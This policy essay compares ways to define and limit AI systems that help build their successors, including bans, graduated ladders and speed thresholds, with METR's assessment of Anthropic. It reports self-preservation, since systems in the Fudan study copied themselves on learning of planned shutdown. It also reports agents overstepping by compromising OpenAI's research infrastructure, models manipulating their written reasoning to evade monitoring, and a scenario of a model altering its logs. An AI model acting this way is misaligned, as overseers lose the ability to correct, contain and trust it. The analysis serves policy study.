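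In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI systems could already copy themselves. They tested two models that anyone could download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They connected each model to software that let it plan, run commands on a computer and read the results. Then they told it to replicate itself on that machine and did not intervene. They counted a trial as a success if a second system with the same functions was running at the end and did not depend on the first.

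The Alibaba model succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Meta model in five, and neither ever refused. Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Five successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. But one clean success is enough to show that a model can do something at all.

The result seemed to contradict OpenAI and Google, which had both reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own, more capable models. Much of the difference came from what each group tested. The companies tested the skills involved in separate tasks, such as installing some other model, while the Fudan researchers tested the whole process of self-replication. The Fudan researchers also had to use downloadable models, because an agent built on a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers cannot make an independent copy of itself. The copy would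 stop working when OpenAI switched the model off.

BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* (2025) objected that the models had only followed orders, using tools that the researchers had supplied, and that nothing had gone rogue. A month later, a larger study by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems had succeeded in copying themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The study also described cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. These cases partly answer BGR's objection, although the researchers had set up the situation to see whether a system would do this.

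The dispute is mostly about permission. The Beijing line concerns copying without "explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers ordered the copying, which is surely approval, and supplied the machine and the tools, which is arguably assistance. The models crossed the line by the researchers' own definition, which required only that nobody interfere once a trial had begun. They also crossed it on the strict reading of "be able to" in the Beijing text, but not on the weaker reading. The experiments are good evidence that open-weight models of 2024 could carry out every step of copying themselves. The first study provides no evidence about whether a model would do so against people's wishes, and neither study produced a better model than the one it started with.

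### What a definition has to settle

Permission is one part of a system's degree of autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the degree and location of human involvement must be specified. Huxiu reports that AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve very little human interaction. A definition based on who wrote the code would therefore cover at least six times as much work as one based on how closely people were involved.

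Full automation is a clear standard, but a developer could easily avoid meeting it. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), thinks a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the rest itself. In practice, Yang points out, people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and they check what it writes. If a rule applied only when people did neither, Alder's developer could avoid it by having one employee choose a goal each morning.

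The size of the improvement also matters, since a rule that covers every gain would cover every bug fix. But small gains compound. If a rule exempted any change that improves training efficiency by less than 5%, thirty-five exempt changes of 2% each would together double the efficiency (1.02^35 ≈ 2).

A model can also be a better product without being a better improver of AI systems. Birch may write better essays than Alder but be no better at AI research. Chen and colleagues describe a "swap test" that gives both models the same system to improve and the same budget, then compares the results. If Alder raises a small model's score from 50 to 55 and Birch raises it from 50 to 58, Birch is the better improver. Of 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four made this kind of comparison. There is currently very little proof that AI systems are getting better at improving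 AI systems, so a rule that requires such proof would be hard to trigger.

The scale of the run also matters. If each of the forty overnight experiments takes 10^21 operations, together they use 4 × 10^22, or 0.04% of a main run of 10^26. Exempting them looks sensible, because the approvers would otherwise have too many requests to review. But the experiments are meant to decide how to train Birch, so an agent could settle most of the important questions inside the exemption.

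A rule limited to general-purpose models would let an agent train a model that forecasts the weather, which few people who worry about self-improvement want to prevent. But it would also let the agent train some narrow models that help to build general ones. According to Huxiu, OpenAI says that AI has improved its chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. Better chips make later training runs cheaper.

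### Whether the system acts on itself

The remaining variable is whether the system acts on itself or on another model. Salvaggio objects that the "self" in recursive self-improvement is unclear, since AI agents are many instances with the same training. In the example, the self could be Alder's weights, the agents running on them, the software around them, or the developer's whole research operation, including its staff. Nothing in the five workflows is self-improvement if the self is the weights. If it is the whole operation, self-improvement is not new, because companies have used their own products to improve themselves for years.

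Salvaggio's deeper point is that someone or something has to generate the signal used to judge whether a change was good, and replace that signal when it stops being useful. If people do this for Birch, they are part of the system that improves, and calling the process *self*-improvement is misleading. Salvaggio argues that a model can't yet generate signals of equal quality for every layer of its own architecture.

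Others keep the term but divide or narrow it. The online post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes "easy" self-improvement, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems, from "hard" self-improvement, in which a system redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that the term should apply only to direct self-modification by a system that understands its own workings. A model without that understanding may notice that its working memory is too small but not know how to enlarge it. A law that used this definition would not cover anything in the example. Lermen still thinks the ordinary process can go wrong, because a new model may learn to cheat on training tasks that a less capable model designed.

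The best answer to Salvaggio's objection is to write the rule without the word "self". In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the defining feature is that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, whether or not any system rewrites itself. A law could make the developer responsible and require it to get approval for the new model. The law would then apply to Birch wherever one draws the boundary around Alder. The objection is stronger against phrases such as "improve itself" in the Beijing statement.

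### Routine development or a loop

The most direct attempt to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. In August 2026 it started a project on self-improving AI with an initial grant of $875,000 and the Future of Life Institute as its partner, according to its announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of the project's series, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell the two apart and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because the same model can be a harmless coding assistant in one setting and control thousands of chips in another.

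The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement by three conditions: an AI system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code; the changes make it "meaningfully more capable"; and it uses the improved version to make further improvements. Routine development may well meet the first two conditions, so the third has to distinguish it from a loop. Alder's faster training code would be routine if the improvements stopped with Birch. It would become part of a loop if the code made Birch a stronger model and Birch then improved the code for its own successor, Cedar.

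This definition captures what worried Good better than the others, but it works poorly as a trigger for requiring approval. The third condition is met only once Birch exists and has begun work on Cedar, when the chance to review Birch's training has passed. Someone would also have to set a threshold for "meaningfully" or judge each case. The Institute expects self-improvement to build up gradually rather than through a single breakthrough, and concedes that there are no agreed signals for when to monitor more closely or pause.

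The table applies three definitions to the five workflows. "Help" is Willison's definition and means that an AI system helps to train its successor. "Launch" means that an AI system starts a training run without a person's confirmation. "Loop" is the Institute's definition.

| Workflow | Help | Launch | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant for a researcher | Covered | Not covered | Doubtful, since a person directs each step |
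| Agent that speeds up training code | Covered | Covered, because it runs the code to time it | Covered once Birch does the same for Cedar |
| Overnight fine-tuning experiments | Covered if the results shape Birch | Covered | Covered if Birch gains from them and then experiments for Cedar |
| Alder grades Birch's answers | Covered | Not covered, because the run has already started | Covered once a better Birch grades Cedar |
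| Agent starts Birch's main run | Covered | Covered | Not covered by the start alone, which improves nothing |

The definitions differ most on the last two rows. Under the launch definition, a model could grade every answer its successor gives without needing anyone's approval. Under the loop definition, an agent could start the most expensive computation in the company's history, as long as people had designed it. The help definition covers both, but it also covers the researcher's coding assistant. The AI Security Institute's standard of full automation covers none of the five rows, because people are involved in each. No single act on the list covers the grader and the main run but not the assistant, so a rule meant to do so would have to name at least two acts and regulate them separately.

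### The five levels of September 2026

A scale avoids having to class each system as either "covered" or "not covered". On 10 September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, posted *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which ranks self-improvement by how much of the process AI controls. They wrote it as a roadmap for building self-improving AI and, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, hope self-improvement can help with the rising cost of developing AI.

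The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. Levels 3 and 4 add decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after release, and at Level 5 AI can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels and put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29 papers) at Level 5. A Level 5 classification doesn't mean that a team has built a runaway loop of self-improvement, and sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an open problem.

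The scale gives some odd results when applied to the example. The agent that starts Birch's main run belongs at Level 1 because it carries out a plan that people made. The overnight agent is closer to Level 3 because it chooses what its small models will learn, even though its experiments use a tiny fraction of the computation. A system can also move up such a scale without training anything. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes software that builds up skills for robots and places it at the first three levels of a similar five-step scale. The paper also notes that people now use "recursive self-improvement" for software agents whose underlying model stays frozen.

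The numbering is not standard either. Chen and colleagues cite another scheme with five levels, numbered 0 to 4, which runs from changes in a system's outputs to changes in the criteria for judging it. A law that referred to "Level 4" would have to specify which scheme it meant.

Whether people can refuse matters more for a rule about approval, and the Chinese scale does not measure it. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests, control access to chips and veto a release. A Level 5 system could therefore comply fully with a rule requiring human approval, while the Level 1 agent that starts Birch's run without asking anyone would break it.

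## Absolute bans compared with graduated limits

Once lawmakers agree which of Alder's contributions to Birch to restrict, they still have to decide whether to forbid that work outright or allow more of it as the safeguards around it improve. Most proposals combine the two approaches.

### Four forms of rule

If a law permanently banned AI systems from starting training runs, Alder's developer could not get an exemption by showing that a particular run was safe. It would have to persuade lawmakers to repeal the law.

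A conditional ban lasts until a stated condition holds, then ends for every developer. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 has this form, since scientific consensus and public support would end the prohibition. Under an approval rule, such as the self-improvement line in the Beijing statement, each approval covers a single case, so a developer has to ask again before the next model trains its own successor.

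A graduated limit attaches different safeguards to different levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, based on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development. The Critical threshold matters more for successors because it also covers models that never leave the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed graduated limits for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and labs would need safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

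Some proposals are harder to classify because they combine bans with graduated limits. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. A board would set red lines on how much authority the project may hand to AI systems, and human oversight would have to grow with the speed of the research. There would also be a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the research, because a 30-fold speedup could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. At that ratio, 100 hours of review a week would become 3,000, the full-time work of 75 people.

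A proposal on Willison's weblog would bar only the lab with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier research, and would give everyone else access to it. The ban would pass to another company whenever the top rank did. But a rival could use the top model to build a better one, so the rule would affect who trains the successor more than whether anyone does.

### A ladder with five rungs

A ladder for Alder's developer might look like this:

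| Rung | What Alder may do | What the developer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistant | Write code and answer questions while a person directs each step | Ordinary code review, and a record of which code Alder wrote |
| 2. Delegate | Finish well-defined tasks that would take a person up to a few days, such as small experiments | Machines without internet access, a cap on computation, and logs that Alder cannot edit |
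| 3. Researcher | Choose its own experiments, and produce training data or grades for Birch | Human checks on a random sample of the grades, monitoring by an unrelated model, and a tested way to stop every agent within minutes |
| 4. Lead developer | Design Birch and prepare its main training run | A safety case that outside experts have reviewed, and a person's sign-off on the launch |
| 5. Full loop | Build Birch, which then builds Cedar, with no human decision in between | No safeguard is enough, and the rung stays closed |

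The requirements are cumulative, so a developer on rung 4 still needs the uneditable logs of rung 2. A developer can also move down. If Alder found a way to alter its logs, the developer would return to rung 1 until it understood how Alder had done so.

Unlike a single definition of the restricted act, a ladder can set different requirements for Alder's five contributions. The coding assistant is on rung 1, the grader on rung 3 and the preparation of the main run on rung 4. An agent that started the main run without asking anyone would break the rule. But somebody has to decide which rung a piece of work belongs on. An agent that spends three days on a task and picks half of its own experiments could be on rung 2 or rung 3, and the developer saves money by calling it rung 2.

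### What 25 researchers said about red lines

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers what they thought of such limits. They invited 182 and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through papers on self-improvement or automated research, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

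Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw three difficulties. The first was that a line precise enough to check, such as a benchmark score, tends to lose its connection to the danger. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes". The second was verification, which a researcher at a frontier developer expected to be "a nightmare". Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The third was timing under competition, since a line that comes too early holds back beneficial work and one that comes too late is useless.

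Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often before the interviewer had raised it. They and others suggested mandatory reports on progress in automating research, and giving outsiders more information about the models that companies use only internally. According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency-based measures. Both findings can be true, because a person can want both reports and a ban, but only the five participants' answers are evidence of a preference for one over the other. Even with mandatory reports, a government that learns that Alder is about to train Birch unsupervised still needs some power to stop the training.

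Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, and said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles, and one said that people who raise the subject at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed the disagreement to their closeness to the work, where they had seen predicted limits repeatedly fail. Sceptics answered that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. If the academics are right, a ban on full automation would have almost no drawbacks for years, because there would be nothing to forbid, but if the company researchers are right, it would be urgent and have serious drawbacks.

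The sample is a weak basis for saying what AI researchers in general believe. About 86% of those invited did not take part, and some of the personal contacts came through a training programme in AI safety, which also funded the study. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts. The question was also broad, because the interviewers defined a red line as a limit whose crossing should trigger "a big response", which could describe one step in a set of graduated limits as well as a ban. They treated a question about a treaty against autonomous copying and self-improvement as optional. The split therefore does not show how many participants would have supported the Beijing line, and the reasons participants gave are more useful than the numbers.

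### The case for a ban

A ban is easy to understand. A former employee of a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that red lines are "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". If an agent asks for permission to start a run, an engineer working under a ban knows the answer at once, without first having to work out which level of a graduated system applies and what it requires. But a ban is only as clear as the act it forbids. Participants in the study noted that even a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, might count as improving AI software. A rule that no AI system may improve AI is therefore unworkable, but a rule that a person must start every main training run is fairly easy to apply.

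Rivals may also find a ban easier to agree on. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that enemy armies could keep to "no gas" more easily than to "some gas", because "some" leaves open how much, where and when. Two developers who agree that only people may start main training runs have only one thing to settle. If they adopt the five-rung ladder, they also have to settle how many grades to check and who qualifies as an outside expert, and each will suspect the other of interpreting the terms in its own favor. But soldiers notice when gas is used, whereas a company cannot see whether a person or an agent started a rival's training run, so even a very simple agreement can collapse for lack of evidence.

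Small exceptions erode a permanent ban less easily than they erode graduated limits, where each request can be modest. If Alder already works alone for three days, a team can ask for four, and after a year of such requests it may be working alone for a month without anyone having decided that it should. An approval rule can erode in the same way, because every approval is an exception, and a manager who has approved fifty runs in a row will find it hard to refuse the next. Even a permanent ban can shrink if people reinterpret its words, for example by deciding that a run has human involvement whenever an employee pressed a button.

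Under a permanent ban, regulators also don't need to measure exactly how capable or autonomous Alder is. They only have to find out whether someone did the forbidden thing. A conditional ban only postpones the measuring, because someone eventually has to judge whether the condition holds. If the condition is safety, that judgement will be harder than any measurement of capability, and far more will depend on it.

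### The case for graduated limits

Graduated limits allow more useful work than an absolute ban does. A ban on every kind of AI help would have ruled out a safety experiment in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, argues that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been intertwined with general progress in AI. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This became possible only once they had models that reasoned in writing. A ban might therefore delay safety methods along with the dangers they address. The same overlap is a problem for graduated limits, because it will be hard to allow AI help with safety research while blocking it for capabilities research.

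A graduated limit can restrict work on one model while barely reducing the total, as figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show. On 7 August 2026, early evidence suggested that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI confined work on it to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the other models had initially used nearly three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The limit succeeded if its aim was to keep a dangerous model in a safer place, but it would have needed to restrict total computing power as well if the aim was to delay the successor.

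People can also learn from small failures on a lower rung before they risk large ones higher up. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service that its training runs relied on and later restored it with more restrictions. A ban on research agents would have prevented the incident, but OpenAI would not have learned about the weakness. But lessons from one rung may not hold on the next, and a monitor that worked well on rung 2 might miss a good deal on rung 4. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

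Graduated limits depend less than a ban on choosing the right moment. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, thinks the full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. No single starting date for a ban suits that whole range. A ban that begins in two years would be a year too late if full automation arrives in one, and developers may lose three years of useful work if it takes five.

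A ban can come too early or too late even if it sets no date. One participant in the interviews expected that any threshold set early would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and events since 2024 partly support this. If governments had enforced the Beijing line in March 2024 against all AI help with new models, they would have stopped coding tools that wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. A ban on full automation alone would act too late, because a breach could be proved only once Birch existed. Outsiders might find out even later, since 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use.

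Graduated limits have several thresholds, so a mistake in one does less harm. This protection is lost if all the thresholds are wrong for the same reason. For example, if they all rely on one test of autonomy and that test underestimates an AI system, the developer will apply every safeguard too late.

### OpenAI's position in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer set out the company's position on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He describes it as AI systems that "independently drive successive generations of increasingly capable AI". He writes that this is not happening today, and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely." OpenAI repeated the position on 21 September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*.

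This ban is conditional on safety, but Lehane does not say what would count as safe or who would decide. Three days earlier, OpenAI had been a little more specific. It admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and wrote that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks." Taken literally, the democratic condition is one that a company cannot meet alone, but OpenAI named no vote, law or institution through which the public would make those choices.

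OpenAI wants outside rules. Lehane asks Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on capability, and asks governments for shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce such bars, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime. The international standards that OpenAI proposed on 21 September are milder. They could specify which automated research should trigger immediate human review, but they would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to make them law. Until governments do so, OpenAI decides whether its own condition is met, and it has a commercial interest in that decision.

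The ban is also narrow, because the word "independently" limits it to rung 5 of the sample ladder. Developers can stay outside it as easily as they can any rule about full automation. OpenAI is working on the lower rungs. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* combines, in one goal, building an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop." By that description, the company is building the researcher while still looking for ways to keep people involved.

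### How a ladder becomes a schedule

OpenAI has set target dates for two systems on the rungs below its ban. The target for its research intern, which belongs on rung 2, was September 2026, and OpenAI says it met it. The target for its automated researcher is March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision, which would put it on rung 3 at least. OpenAI gave no dates for the safeguards. If monitoring is still inadequate in March 2028, the company will have to choose between meeting its target and being cautious. Lehane writes that safety should come first in such a case, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026.

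Any ladder can turn into a schedule in this way, because a list of what rung 3 requires is also a work plan for getting there. Once a developer has completed the list, refusing to let it climb looks arbitrary. Competition gives developers a reason to climb. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doubts that greatly accelerating such research is right for the field as a whole. Aguirre, whose organisation campaigns against attempting self-improvement, sees the same gradual climb in Anthropic's charts. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he describes AI as doing more and more of the research and getting "closer and closer to fully autonomous".

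A developer that sets its own graduated limits can also change them when it reaches them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules as its models approached the Critical threshold. The company tightened network access and permissions in its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The pause is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop at a high threshold. But OpenAI was free to rewrite its rules just as they became burdensome, and it could loosen them next time.

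Some features make a ladder less likely to become a schedule. Lawmakers could keep rung 5 closed by statute, so that completing a list of safeguards would not open it. A developer could have to stay on its current rung, with no target date for moving up, until it produces positive evidence that the next rung is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a wide gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that force a pause, which leaves time to act on a warning. A hard limit on the speedup would also help, as long as good performance does not raise it. This ladder would have a ban at the top, and its weakest point would be the step from rung 4 to rung 5, because the two rungs differ only in a formal approval if the person who signs off on each launch always says yes.

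## Measured thresholds that would stop or slow development

Limits that tighten in steps work only if someone can tell when a developer has reached the next step, and thresholds are the usual way to do this. Someone measures a quantity and compares the result with a level chosen in advance. If the result reaches that level, the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or halting. Suppose Alder's developer has promised to stop training Birch once Alder can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours. If testers find that Alder can complete 200-hour tasks, the developer has to stop.

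The measurement may come before or after the effect people worry about. Alder's score on research tasks is a leading indicator, because testers can get it before Alder starts work on Birch. A lagging indicator would be Birch arriving in a fifth of the usual time. That would be better evidence that Alder speeds up research, but the extra progress would already have happened.

### Thresholds for the speed of progress

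OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "Critical" level for self-improvement, and an online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, quotes its wording. A model reaches this level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". A model also qualifies if it causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that equivalent progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules.

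If "several months" means six, a fivefold pace would produce 5 × 6 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate before OpenAI has to stop. A twofold pace would produce 12 months of progress in the same period. The 30-month estimate is low because it leaves out progress made while the pace is rising. If the pace rose steadily from normal to fivefold over a year, that year would add 36 months of progress, for a total of 66 months' worth in a year and a half.

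OpenAI also does not define a generational improvement, explain how to measure whether two improvements are equivalent, or specify how many months count as several. It names no test for the research-scientist agent. According to the critique, a fivefold acceleration might lie within the measurement error, since Epoch AI's estimate of how long it takes for training to become twice as efficient runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That threefold range could easily mask a doubling of the pace but is unlikely to mask a fivefold increase, so this objection is stronger against lower thresholds than against OpenAI's.

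Anthropic has such a lower threshold, which version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) described as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the version in effect since July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs.

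The difference between capabilities and productivity is very large. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods, which get a stronger model out of the same compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units without faster growth in compute, better methods have to contribute three, so researchers must find them three times as fast. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute are equally important:

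pace of research = √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same compute, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest ideas are found first. The model also implies that doubling researchers' productivity speeds up the search for methods by about 1.4 times and overall progress by only about 1.2 times. The equal weights are an assumption, but progress would speed up less than productivity without them too. If Anthropic had chosen productivity as its measure, it would have crossed the threshold by March 2026, even if the fourfold gain its staff estimated had been twice the true figure.

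Anthropic's threshold is easier to reach than OpenAI's, but the duty attached to it is much weaker. The company introduced its policy in 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. GovAI, a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under version 3.0 of the policy, crossing the threshold for automated research commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap, which it describes as "ambitious but achievable", but does not require the company to stop anything.

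Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 has one level for speed and one for autonomy. A model reaches the speed level if it can substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It reaches the autonomy level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. An agent that could replace a team at ten times the cost would therefore fall below the autonomy level, even though a company in a hurry might be willing to pay that much.

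### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public test of a speed threshold is METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR training metrics, data on compute and staffing, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 employees but did not try the unreleased models itself.

The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. METR dated models that Anthropic never released by when most employees got access. The result depends heavily on the method, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* and Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

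| Method | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about difficulty. METR found that most of the alternatives to that assumption fit the data about equally well.

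The team's judgement also drew on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative had been removed. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check whether the hidden evidence supports a figure of 2 rather than 1.4. Brinsa reports that METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

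Several people have offered other explanations for the rise. The public models' scores alone could reflect one jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores keep climbing faster. The rise could also combine a jump with faster progress afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an online commenter fitted the same data with a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

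The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more troublesome explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models, the comment points out, also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may simply have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the 2024 part of this account, finding that progress at the frontier accelerated by 90% in April of that year.

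METR partly agrees. It thinks much of the initial speedup in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted, so nostalgebraist's explanation is hard to rule out from public evidence.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

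The measured pace is too close to twice the old one, and too uncertain, to show whether it has doubled. METR's baseline could also make the increase look larger than it was, because it includes a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Attribution is less of an obstacle. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This is less than a doubling, but the policy requires only that the acceleration be plausibly due to AI.

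Informed people reached different conclusions from similar evidence. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. According to Brinsa, METR used a leading indicator from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. A rule with an exact threshold may impose a duty at 2 but not at 1.97, even though no measurement of research speed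 can distinguish the two.

Anthropic used a forecast to decide whether it had met the threshold. In early November 2026 it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it declared in a new filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. The words "or expect" in the policy let Anthropic act before the measurements were conclusive, which removes much of the delay of a lagging indicator. The same words would also let a less cautious company continue development by forecasting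 no unusual progress.

Anthropic slowed down somewhat in the following weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As a voluntary experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

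The statistician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that a runaway loop would take six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while the proposed legal period would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures may overstate the delay, because the previous model can keep working on the successor during the wait. The legal period would at least give testers time to find problems that take more than two weeks to appear.

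### A halt at two-month tasks

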